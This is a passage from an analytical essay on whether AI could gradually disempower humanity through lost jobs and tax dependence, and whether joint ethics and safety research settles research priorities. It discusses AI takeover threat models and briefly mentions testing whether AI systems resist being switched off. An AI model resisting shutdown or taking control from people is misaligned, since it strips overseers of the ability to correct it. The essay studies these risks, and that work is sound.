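Governments might listen less to people whose taxes they no longer needed, but this is less certain. The main evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, so they depend less on everyone else. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, goes further and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained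 one. These examples suggest that such income helps rulers who already face few limits, but not that it destroys strong institutions. Many democracies also treat pensioners generously because they vote, even though they no longer work.

People would also have to lose the means to resist. Even dictators need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could replace them and help governments stop protests before they grow, though no government can yet run an army without human soldiers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research showing that AI surveillance has spread quickly in both democracies and dictatorships. This shows that governments want such tools, but not that the tools can defeat a mass movement.

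Finally, the loss would have to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. History can't provide direct evidence about whether such a loss would last, because every past regime has depended on people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies sliding towards disaster as changes reinforce one another without meaningful opposition. But workers can strike and voters can elect new parties, and they may do so long before AI takes their jobs, because people act on what they expect to happen. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. This could delay a response, but doesn't mean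 that resistance would fail. Even if Jedlička is right, a major social conflict over AI could itself do great damage.

The whole path is much less likely than any one of its steps. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the path would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵), and at 50% per step it would have a 3% chance. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. His estimate is a personal judgement and also covers other routes. None of this evidence can show whether the chance of the path that begins with lost jobs is closest to 3%, 33% or some other figure.

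### Does shared work remove the need to choose?

Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate social risks from existential ones, and that the way social harms build up deserves as much attention as the ways a superintelligence might fail. If most good research served both aims, people could stop arguing about which to prioritize.

Some research serves both purposes. One example is the autoencoder, a program that learns a new way to represent data, from which it can rebuild the original. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers use autoencoders to study bias in what models have learned, while safety researchers use them to find concepts people can interpret. Roytburg and Miller propose tests in which a model must both treat groups fairly and withstand attempts to get around its safeguards.

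Better economic statistics could also serve both kinds of research. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares that go to labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A labour economist could use these figures to study inequality, and someone worried about gradual disempowerment could use them as an early warning of it.

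*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real use of AI models for patterns of disempowerment. It suggests a link to existential risk, since teams of people and AI might outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. Evidence of this would matter both to psychologists concerned about today's users and to people concerned about humanity's future.

Other research serves only one aim. Testing whether an AI system would resist being switched off does little for an artist whose work a company used without permission, and finding a fair way to pay that artist does little to stop an AI takeover. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. Growth in safety research also doesn't automatically help with social harms. Silva found that only 30 of 3,307 safety and ethics papers at four machine learning conferences focused on race, and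 that research on racial harm had grown only in line with ethics research.

The two aims can even conflict within a single subject. *Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. Such a tax could pay for benefits that keep unemployed people out of poverty. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that depends on AI revenue and hands out benefits needs its citizens less and makes them more dependent on it. They still propose taxing AI as a stopgap. An economist who studied only whether the benefits reduced poverty might recommend a policy that weakened people's political position.

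Even when a study helps with both problems, a more specialised one may do more good. Suppose that a joint study achieves 60% as much on each problem as a study devoted to that problem alone. If the two problems are equally good places for the next study, the joint study is worth 1.2 specialised ones. But if the next study on existential risk is worth 27 times as much as one on wider effects, as in the earlier example of marginal value, the joint study is worth

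0.6 × 27 + 0.6 × 1 = 16.8

compared with 27 for a study of existential risk alone. It would have to achieve more than 96% as much on each problem (27 / 28) to be the better choice. Joint research is therefore most attractive to people who already value the two aims about equally, and it won't settle the argument between people who don't.

There are also good reasons not to call every harm that might contribute to a catastrophe "existential". Almost anything could qualify, including poor schools and weak local newspapers. If every ethics paper counted because social harms might add up, 1,213 papers from 2025 in Silva's collection would be reclassified as existential-risk research. A donor might then conclude that the subject was no longer neglected, even though no new research had been done. Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event, not a combination of events that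 are bad in sum. Stretching the term could also imply that discrimination matters only if it might help to end civilisation, but people who suffer discrimination have a complaint whether or not it does.

Ord's rule seems too strict, however, because a permanent loss of humanity's future would be just as bad if it happened slowly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise treats gradual disempowerment as similar to other ways of losing control of AI. A workable compromise is to classify a study by whether it investigates how a harm could become permanent. Under this test, a study of whether people who lose their economic role can later win back political power would count as both kinds of research, while an estimate of how many accountants will lose their jobs would count only as research on wider effects.
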